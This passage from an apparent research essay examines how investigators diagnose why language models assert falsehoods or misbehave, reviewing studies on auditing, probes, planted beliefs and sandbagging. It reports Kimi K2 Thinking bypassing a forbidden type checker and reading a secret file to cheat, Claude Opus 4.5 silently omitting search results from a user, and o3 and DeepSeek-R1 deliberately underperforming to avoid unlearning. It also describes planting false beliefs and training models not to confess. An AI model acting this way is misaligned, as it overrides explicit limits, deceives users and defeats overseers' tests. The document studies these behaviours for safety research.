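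By these definitions, a model that states a false belief is making a mistake, even if faulty rewards produced the belief. A model that states a claim it knows is false may also be making a mistake, if it thinks the user wants the falsehood. MASK can show that a model contradicted its own belief, but only further tests can show that the model also knew the user would object.

### Reading the reasoning, then editing the situation

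*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning and list hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then change the prompt or the environment so that the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and run the model again. Nobody knows the true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement among several independent experiments.

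The investigator should rerun the original situation many times before editing anything, because the incident that drew attention may be rare. If a model misbehaves in 13% of runs, ten runs after an irrelevant edit will show no misbehaviour about 25% of the time, and the edit will seem to have stopped it. With thirty runs, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in building test scenarios, called circular analysis. Suppose researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall, partly because almost any change to a scenario tuned to produce misbehaviour would reduce it, so the fall is poor evidence that the model was protecting itself.

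Reruns also need the same starting point, including the full message history and a copy of the files the model could see. If the model used live websites, an exact rerun may be impossible.

Much of this work can be automated. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to explain it. In one case, the system concluded that misleading parameter names had caused Google's Gemma model to make a coding error. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

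### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In one investigation in *Model Incrimination*, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was asked to add an automatic type checker to a software library and commit the change (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the checker, but the prompt ruled out bypassing it. The model did so anyway in 13% of runs.

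Its written reasoning suggested a motive. It often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators then tested three predictions, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises:

| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave fewer type errors to fix | If the model is avoiding effort, workarounds should become rarer | They became steadily rarer |
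| Describe the situation in the third person and ask what to do | If the model misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say not to fix the errors | It never did |
| Let the model choose how widely a reviewer will look | If the model is hiding something, it should choose a narrow review more often after a workaround | It did not |

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that sincerely thought many old errors lay outside its task would also take fewer workarounds as the number of errors fell. The model's answer to the third-person question was always to fix the errors, which helps to rule out this explanation.

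But a model can judge a situation differently from outside than from within it. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at a number-guessing game by opening the file that contained the secret number. When investigators continued the conversation and asked whether this was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they showed it the same transcript as an outside case. Third-person answers therefore show that the model can recognise a violation, but not that it recognised this one while committing it.

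The review test produced no sign of concealment, but the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them. The investigators concluded that the model tends to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. A positive control would make the null result more informative. If a model told to hide its workaround chose the narrow review, the investigators would at least know that the test can detect concealment.

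### Claude Opus 4.5 and the invented news stories

While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested an early version with an automated auditor, a second model that played both the user and the tools. The auditor asked what Claude would most like to look up. Claude chose interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and ran a web search. The auditor returned invented news stories in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude had been told that the user would not see the search results. It didn't mention the stories and gave a cheerful summary of progress in the field, as if the search had returned that.

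According to Anthropic, Claude mistook the stories for a *prompt injection*, text that someone plants in a web page or tool result to manipulate a model. Some of Claude's training had taught it to ignore such text, and it had apparently learned to do so without telling the user. Without this explanation, it would be natural to suspect that Claude was protecting its developer.

The evidence came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can try to label. A feature associated with prompt injections was active on the fake stories, and another associated with ignoring prompt injections was active just before the reply. Anthropic then found the same pattern in other training transcripts, including one where the injected text only told Claude to write in capital letters. That case helps because ignoring the instruction did nothing for Anthropic's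 reputation.

Even with this explanation, the incident isn't clearly a mistake. Features that Anthropic labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were active too. Anthropic also had the model continue a document that analysed the transcript. Most of these analyses were favourable to the reply, but 12 of 30 included the possibility that it was uncooperative or deceptive. Claude may have left out the stories for a harmless reason and still have registered that it was misleading the user about its search.

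Such readings are also weak evidence about causes. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict from a transcript whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, but they predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. Most of the behaviours tested were simpler than Claude's, but Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive.

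Rerunning the test with edited search results would check Anthropic's explanation more directly. The auditor could return equally suspicious stories about an unrelated company. If Claude ignores those too, it probably wasn't protecting Anthropic. The auditor could also return bad news about Anthropic that looks like an ordinary search result. If Claude ignored the original stories because it suspected an injection, it should report this news.

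### The dispute over sandbagging in o3

*Sandbagging* is deliberately doing badly on a test. In one common setup, a model taking an arithmetic test finds a file saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers won't deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Some models then give wrong answers to sums they can do. They state falsehoods they don't believe, and researchers disagree about why.

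According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, DeepSeek-R1 often read the file as an instruction to score badly. Investigators tried two sets of edits to clear up the misunderstanding without telling the model to do its best:

- They removed a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the file longer, and marked the passage about consequences as being for developers only.
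- They moved that passage into a change log, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it during the test.

R1's sandbagging almost disappeared. The same edits worked on OpenAI's o3, and the investigators concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained both models' behaviour.

One result for R1 fits this conclusion poorly. When the investigators only added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, R1 still sandbagged in 50 of 143 runs (35%). In many of these runs, it acknowledged the sentence and then justified sandbagging anyway, in one case arguing that it would be deployed only if it avoided doing too well. The investigators took this to mean that the sentence had not cleared up the confusion. It could equally mean that R1 understood the request but gave more weight to deployment.

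For o3, the objection came from a researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). That study found that o3 sandbagged when the file described a high score as a threat to its deployment or abilities, but not when the file described other consequences. If o3 were reading any such file as an instruction, it should have sandbagged in those cases too.

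The investigators replied that the prompt included a reference to deploying the model, so only a threat to deployment would conflict with it and confuse the model about what the user wanted. The researcher then produced results for prompts without any reference to deployment, with 200 runs for each condition. Many of these prompts still led to statistically significant sandbagging when the file contained a threat to deployment or a threat of unlearning, and none did with the control consequences. The investigators accepted that this answered their objection. They had already conceded that their original conclusion was too strong.

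The two sets of experiments are compatible. The edits show that most of o3's sandbagging in that setup depended on something in the original wording, and confusion is a plausible explanation. The later results show that the kind of consequence also matters, which confusion alone doesn't explain. The researcher claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences accounts for some of the sandbagging.

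The researcher also warned that someone who tries enough edits can almost always find one that removes a bad behaviour. The investigators could fairly reply that they designed their edits for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. But even a well-chosen edit shows only that a behaviour depended on the thing removed. In the case of the two towns called Maren, removing either cause removed the whole error.

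### Strategic and non-strategic factors

Single cases show little about how much incentives affect models in general. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore independently varied 12 features of a model's situation. They call six of these features *strategic* because they affect whether breaking the rules would serve a goal the model might have. The other six are for comparison.

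| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| The prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| The model's goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Someone plans to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review the model's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| The bad action would achieve its purpose | The date |
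| The model's reasoning is private | The label around its written reasoning |

Each of 11 test environments gave the model a chance to do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. The researchers set the factors at random, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and fitted the formula

odds of a bad action = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)),

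where b sets the baseline and each c is the effect of one factor F.

They then measured how much the factors improved the formula's predictions, using a standard measure of fit called log-likelihood. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B from the non-strategic factors alone, and C from all 12. The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C.

The strategic factors' share is the average of their contributions when added first (A) and when added last (C − B), divided by the total (C). For example, if A = 60, B = 50 and C = 100, the share is 55%. It was between 30% and 70% for most models, and slightly over half overall.

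UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* presents this as support for the view that earlier, one-off examples of bad behaviour partly reflected real misalignment. The paper says, more cautiously, that its results don't directly settle whether models are misaligned. That caution seems right, because the figure divides up only the part of the behaviour that the 12 factors explain, and UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have given a different split. Also, one of the strategic factors is a goal stated in the prompt, and a model that pursues it may just be following instructions.

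The individual factors are more informative. Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's, multiplied the odds of a bad action by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, although it should strongly affect a model that was calculating consequences. The researchers note that their cues about this were subtler than those about goals, so models may have missed them.

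Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. Goal conflict had an especially strong effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where the user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the goals conflicted, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The scoring counted this as a bad action, but checking with the user is a sensible response to conflicting goals.

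### Separating stable errors from noise

Some errors need no motive because they are noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate noise from consistent error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely individual answers vary around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues sample one trained model repeatedly, so their method also works when retraining is impossible.

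Suppose a tester asks ten times whether to bake a cake at 350°F, 450°F or 250°F, and 350°F is right. Each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen temperature and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). If the model gives the three temperatures four, three and three times, its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. The table compares this model with two others:

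| Answers of 350 / 450 / 250 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1 / 9 / 0 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 55% |

The third model is mostly guessing. Noise can't explain the first model's errors, because that model gives the same wrong answer every time, as one with a persistent false belief would.

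The split doesn't show where the bias came from, though. One model might have learned 450°F from false documents, while another learned to give that answer because graders rewarded it. Both would output 450°F ten times out of ten, so both belong in the first row.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. This doesn't separate the two models either. A model that learns to predict false text and a model that gives the answer graders reward both follow their training objectives, so the fault in both cases is in the objective. Goal misgeneralisation would make a model depart from its training objective, but so would an architectural limit that stops the model from learning what its training rewards.

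A model can have a motive even when its errors are highly incoherent. When a task has only two outcomes, incoherence under this measure equals the share of runs that are correct. Kimi K2 Thinking took a workaround in 13% of runs, so its error-incoherence would be 87%, which looks like almost pure noise. But it took workarounds less often when the task required less work, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort.

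Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model that deceives its user in one run out of eight would also score as incoherent. Sampling can show how consistently a model errs, but finding out why requires changing the situation.

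### Why a motive can remain uncertain

Even when an edit stops a behaviour, several motives can still explain it. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, which the reminder corrected. But a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself. To distinguish these explanations, a private reminder would have to be tested separately from a report that someone will read.

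Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models often mentioned that they might be in a test, and that a conflict between the model's goals and people's made them more likely to do so. Adding a conflict to a scenario therefore changes both the model's incentives and how artificial the scenario seems.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 by suppressing activations associated with it. This modestly increased bad behaviour in automated audits. Suppressing randomly chosen features caused a smaller increase, so part of the change probably came from disturbing the network.

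Human categories of motive may not apply to models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes the researcher Jack Lindsey's suggestion that one circuit in a model could drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. The question of whether such a model "knew" it was doing wrong may have no clear answer, and something like this could explain the mixed readings from Claude Opus 4.5. In practice, the same work treats a motive as a simple description that helps predict what a model will do across many situations, an approach that resembles Dennett's intentional stance. "Avoids effort" is a useful description of Kimi if it also predicts the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to type errors.

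A model's written reasoning may omit the cause of its behavior, since, as *Model Incrimination* acknowledges, such reasoning isn't always faithful. Future models may also reason less transparently or without writing their reasoning down. Investigators would then lose their main source of hypotheses, and they can't design an edit to test a motive nobody has thought of.

All the cases so far also lack a known right answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes building two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and checking whether an investigation can tell them apart.

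## Trying the tests on models whose false belief was planted

Tests for the cause of a false belief need to be tried on models where the cause is already known. Medical researchers judge a new blood test in a similar way, by trying it on patients whom a biopsy has shown to have the disease and on others who don't have it. Nobody knows for certain why some chatbots insisted that a seahorse emoji exists, so an investigator who blames the training text has no known cause to check that diagnosis against. When a researcher has planted the falsehood by a known route, the investigator can check whether the test identifies that route.

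### How researchers plant a cause

The most common way to plant a false belief is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on documents that assume the belief is true. Another method uses demonstrations. Researchers record a model's conversations under a system prompt that tells it how to behave, then train a model on those conversations without the prompt. The trained model behaves roughly as if the prompt were still there. Researchers can also plant a cause during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI, and found that adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse.

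Planting doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 published models, each with a planted habit. Only seven passed, meaning they showed the habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Planted lies are even harder to verify. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with planted lies and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

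### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) planted false answers in Qwen3.6-27B and measured what happened to its beliefs and to its behaviour on unrelated questions. The false answers covered arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, a model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. In one trivia example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the mildest level, in London at the middle one, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst.

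They then trained a separate copy of the model on each level, and another on correct answers for comparison. The data contained nothing harmful to read, but training on it still caused emergent misalignment, as training on bad medical advice can. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the trained copy became. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on one set of questions and 0.7 on another. The copies mostly kept their general knowledge, so simple damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

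Three measurements of the trained copies' beliefs disagreed:

- *Generated answers.* When asked new questions on the subject, the copies gave answers about as wrong as the ones in their training data.
- *Multiple-choice probabilities.* The researchers listed the true answer beside one wrong answer from each level, and put every option in every position to cancel any preference for a letter. The copies still gave the true answer more probability.
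- *Truth probe.* The more wrong the training data, the less the probe could tell the trained kind of answer from the truth.

The multiple-choice test suggests that the model didn't believe the falsehoods, though a tester who relied on the generated answers or the probe might have concluded that it did.

### The same false fact, taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly held, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. They then collected false answers to everyday questions related to each fact, using two system prompts. In one, they told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. In the other, they gave a coherent account of a world in which Remain had won and told the model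 that it knew this to be true. They deleted both prompts before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

All the models trained under instruction learned to assert the false version, and the story-trained models were taught the same claims. But on questions from UK AISI, training on the story caused less misalignment than training under instruction for 11 of the 12 facts, and about the same amount for the twelfth. On the other set of questions, it caused less for all 12, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if the two methods were equivalent. The size of the difference varied a lot, and for a few facts it was almost zero.

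The researchers explain this by how much of the old belief survived. They measured it with a truth probe as

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / σ,

where σ is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means that the probe still rates the true version higher. Most story-trained models had values below zero, which suggests that they had come to believe the falsehood. Among the models trained under instruction, misalignment rose with surviving belief, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted.

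The experiment gives good evidence that the way a falsehood is taught matters, but weaker evidence that disbelief is the reason. The correlation of 0.77 comes from only about a dozen facts, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The researchers also didn't change belief without changing other things. In the four-subject experiment, the answers that were disbelieved more were also more absurd, and a model might learn from absurd answers to play a careless or hostile character. In the twelve-fact experiment, the two datasets came from models following different instructions. A simple classifier that counted words could tell the datasets apart 89% of the time, but only about 60% on a fact it hadn't seen. Clarke and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from lists of numbers written by another copy, even when the trait doesn't show in the text. A copy told to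 give wrong answers might pass on some of its dishonesty in the same way.

The probe results are also hard to reconcile. Misalignment was highest in the four-subject experiment where the probe had most trouble separating the falsehood from the truth, but highest in the twelve-fact experiment where the probe separated them best. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues interpret both results as conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true, but a tester couldn't use the same probe reading to predict misalignment in both experiments. A more direct test would push one trained model's activations towards or away from representing the falsehood as true and check whether its misalignment changes.

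All the models came from the Qwen and Gemma families, and all were trained by adjusting a small set of added weights. None were trained with SDF, which often produces deeper beliefs.

### Identical answers and chains of causes

Even with these limits, the experiment shows that two models can make the same false assertion while differing in whether they still represent the truth. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner example. Two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe reading the activations scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

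Cooney and colleagues found that probes worked poorly on trained lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded with a probe trained on 163,016 labelled conversations, using input from several layers and many tokens at once. This suggests that the earlier failure came partly from the probes and their training data, and may not be a permanent limit. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues could compare the lying model with an honest one, and someone investigating a natural falsehood usually has only one model.

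The other lesson is that training a model on false answers can cause broader misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, researchers put false answers in the training data, the model learned to assert them, and broader misalignment followed. So when a model asserts a falsehood and also behaves badly in unrelated conversations, a bad goal may not have produced the falsehood. The misalignment might then lead the model to make further false statements, in which case the data would be their indirect cause.

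Ordinary data filters would probably miss the start of such a chain. One safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, and a judging model flagged at most 1.25%, although both caught about 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Testing checkpoints from training would help more, because it can show whether the false assertion or the bad behaviour appeared first. Here, correcting the data before training should prevent the false assertion and the bad behaviour.

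### What blind audits have found

In a blind audit, one group plants something in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model (an automatic grader used in training) and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes 52 planted biases and reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

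Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, since people can't repeat it once they know the answer. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to solving it. The researchers had used this challenge while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new case.

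*AuditBench* tests more kinds of model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including inventing citations about AI safety and agreeing with users who are wrong. They planted each behaviour with either synthetic documents or demonstrations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it, which makes 56 models. Before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The stronger of the two methods, which also penalised confessions, cut both rates to 2% or less.

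An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | Chat | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, over many prompts | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
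| Having the model write the user's messages, over many prompts | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion, over many prompts | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |

Access to activations helped only on the easier models. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, five tools that used activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. A later method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains added weights to make models report what they have learned. In that paper's comparison, it scored 59% on the benchmark, while the next-best method scored 53% and the best method using activations scored 44%.

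Plain text completion worked much better when researchers had planted the behaviour with documents than with demonstrations. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts for the two groups of document-trained models, and the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% for the demonstration-trained models. Testing an auditing tool only on document-trained models would therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

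These success rates, however, measure only how often the agent named the behaviour, such as inventing citations. It did not have to say whether documents, demonstrations or rewards had produced that behaviour. It also had no access to the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier challenge.

Anthropic has published the record of one agent's attempt at that challenge, and this agent did try to name a cause. The training data described a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, and according to the agent's notes, the model had also gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. After 30 turns, the agent blamed the reward model. After 132 turns, it had found the fictional study in the training data and blamed the documents. By the end, it was 95% confident that someone had fabricated content across nearly every area of knowledge. False documents and rewards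 probably both contributed, but the agent replaced one explanation with the other instead of testing them together.

If a system prompt can suppress a behaviour, that doesn't prove the behaviour came from training text rather than the architecture. A prompt can also remove an architectural error, for example by telling a model to spell out a word before counting its letters. The agent missed this when it found that system prompts could suppress all the odd behaviours and took that as proof that they came from training text. The same argument would also mislead a human investigator.

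### Audits with harmless models mixed in

An audit can test for false alarms only if some of the models are harmless. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore gave a team at UK AISI five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly, compared with the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless. It had missed one of the underperformers and flagged all three harmless models.

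The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperformers, which let the team identify the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. The team ended with two of five correct.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, where a person working with an auditing agent caught all three planted saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which probably explains much of the difference. Each audit covered only five models, so neither result gives a reliable error rate.

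### One false claim planted in three ways

These audits leave out the experiment that a diagnosis most needs. Researchers would plant one false claim by three different routes, match the models on how often they assert it, and ask investigators to name the cause. The invented towns of Marén, a port, and Maren, which is inland, could supply the claim that Maren is a port:

| Model | Training text | Accents | Rewards |
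|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Accurate | Kept | Favour true answers |
| Data-caused | Accurate, plus many pages calling Maren a port | Kept | Favour true answers |
| Reward-caused | Accurate | Kept | Favour "Maren is a port" |
| Architecture-caused | Accurate | Dropped | Favour true answers |

The control should answer that Maren is inland. Each of the other models differs from it in one respect, so the correct diagnosis for each is clear, even though changing something else might also remove the error, as in the original example. Researchers would have to run the belief tests on the reward-caused model as well. If it asserts the claim without believing it, the experiment compares a false assertion with two false beliefs, and the investigators might tell the models apart by that difference alone.

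Researchers can plant a false belief through data or rewards by starting from a finished model, but to plant one through architecture they need to pretrain a model from scratch. Fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights without changing its design. If researchers only removed accents from the questions they gave a finished model, it would probably still say that Maren is inland, because it would have learned about the two towns under separate names. To mix the towns up, it has to learn about both under one name. Changing the number of layers raises a similar problem, because the existing weights work only in the arrangement in which they were trained. Researchers should pretrain the other models from scratch too, since otherwise the difference in training history could reveal which model's false belief came from its architecture.

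Using small models would keep the computing time manageable. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 83 hours on one H100 chip at the speed assumed earlier for Olmo 3. Training twenty models for each of the three causes would take about 5,000 hours on the same chip. But such small models might be too weak for some of the belief tests, and their results might not carry over to a large assistant.

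If only one model's tokeniser dropped accents, anyone who inspected it would guess the answer. Some of the other models should therefore have odd tokenisers, false documents or faulty rewards that have nothing to do with Maren. Researchers would also have to check for accidental clues. An error in *AuditBench*'s original training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues later fixed, made many models with the stronger concealment training write imaginary replies from the user. An investigator who noticed this could have identified the training method without learning anything about the planted behaviour.

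### What a positive test is worth

Such an experiment would show how far each test should change an investigator's mind. Take an invented example. A test for misaligned goals comes out positive in 16 of 20 models whose falsehood came from a goal, and in 4 of 20 whose falsehood came from data. A positive result is then four times as likely in the goal-caused models:

(16/20) / (4/20) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

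This number is the *likelihood ratio*. To use it, the investigator needs an estimate of the odds before the test. Suppose that, for falsehoods of this kind, there is one goal-caused case for every nine data-caused ones. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives

1/9 × 4 = 4/9.

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or 31%, so the test has about tripled the probability of a goal-related cause from 10%. Data is still more than twice as likely to be the cause. If goals caused 10% of 130 cases, that would be 13 cases, and about 10 of them would test positive. About 23 of the 117 cases caused by data would also test positive.

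A negative result is more decisive here. It divides the odds by four, to 1 in 36, which leaves a probability of under 3%.

Twenty models of each kind are too few to estimate the likelihood ratio precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.9, which would put the final probability anywhere from 15% to 52%. A second test with the same ratio would raise the probability from 31% to 64%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent, which is probably not true of two probes trained on the same statements. *Knowingly Wrong* also gives a reason to expect false alarms, because training on false data can itself make a model misaligned and so trigger a test for bad goals.

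The starting odds are the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody has a large collection of natural false beliefs with confirmed causes to estimate them from. The example also ignores architectural causes, which would need their own prior probability and rate of positive tests.

### How planted models differ from natural ones

The likelihood ratio is useful only if the test performs similarly on false beliefs that arose naturally. Suppose it came out positive for 50% of those caused by goals and 40% of those caused by data. The ratio would be 1.25, and a positive result would raise the probability that goals are the cause only from 10% to about 12%.

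Planted false beliefs probably differ somewhat from natural ones. Researchers usually plant a falsehood late in training, with many examples on one narrow subject. *Diff Mining* reports the argument that such training makes models unrealistically easy to detect, and Sheshadri and colleagues give the same warning about their own models. A natural false belief may come from a few thousand pages scattered among millions in pretraining, and leave a much fainter trace.

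Planted models can also be harder to catch than models that developed the same problem on their own. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained underperformance directly into theirs, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. So it isn't safe to assume that a test's success rate on planted models is too high and should be lowered.

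Most planted false beliefs have a single intended cause, while natural ones often have several. An investigator who has practised only on single causes may stop after finding one, as the agent did when it moved from rewards to documents. Researchers could include some models whose false belief requires two causes, like the German-speaking models studied by Clarke and colleagues.

The best check would use a set of false beliefs that nobody planted, where a developer had found the cause of each by changing it and retraining the model. Developers have the checkpoints and data to do this by rerunning the stage of training where a falsehood first appeared. They could then give outside investigators the original model without telling them the cause, and see whether the investigators reach the same answer using the tests.

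## A worked diagnosis of models that deny the current date

Since late 2025, users have seen several leading chatbots deny the date or dismiss real news as invented. People have blamed the training cutoff, long reinforcement learning in artificial settings, training to resist prompt injection, overfitting, and product settings that control when a chatbot searches the web. Anyone can check whether a chatbot is wrong about the date or the news, but only the developers have the training data and checkpoints that would help test these explanations.

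### The record

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, the model denied that the year was 2025 when he told it so. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that its pretraining data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It kept rejecting his evidence until he turned on web search, then apologised and described "a massive case of temporal shock". Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users described having similar arguments with language models, some of them about who held political office.

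By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's answers about recent events were mostly right, but its reasoning, which users can open, was often wrong. When one user asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results, dated 2026, as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". On a question about the vice president, the reasoning called the results "almost certainly simulated". The prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning cited this as further evidence of a test. The user picked these examples, so they don't show how often this happened.

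On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reprints several of the replies. ChatGPT denied the event rather than the date, answering "That didn't happen" and suggesting that sensational headlines had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, said such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* gives credit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini. Claude first doubted the event, then searched the web and corrected itself.

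### What the models believed

In Karpathy's conversation, Gemini kept denying the date after it was challenged and shown contrary evidence, and in February similar doubts appeared on several different questions. But nobody seems to have published repeated runs of one prompt, or a comparison with facts the model certainly knows, so how deeply it holds the belief is unknown.

Gemini's answers also disagreed with its reasoning in an unusual way. In February, it gave true answers while reasoning that the facts in them were probably fictional, whereas models trained to deny political facts give false answers despite having the correct information. A tester who graded only Gemini's answers would have found nothing wrong. Its reasoning may have included the same doubts in January, when it answered WIRED's question correctly.

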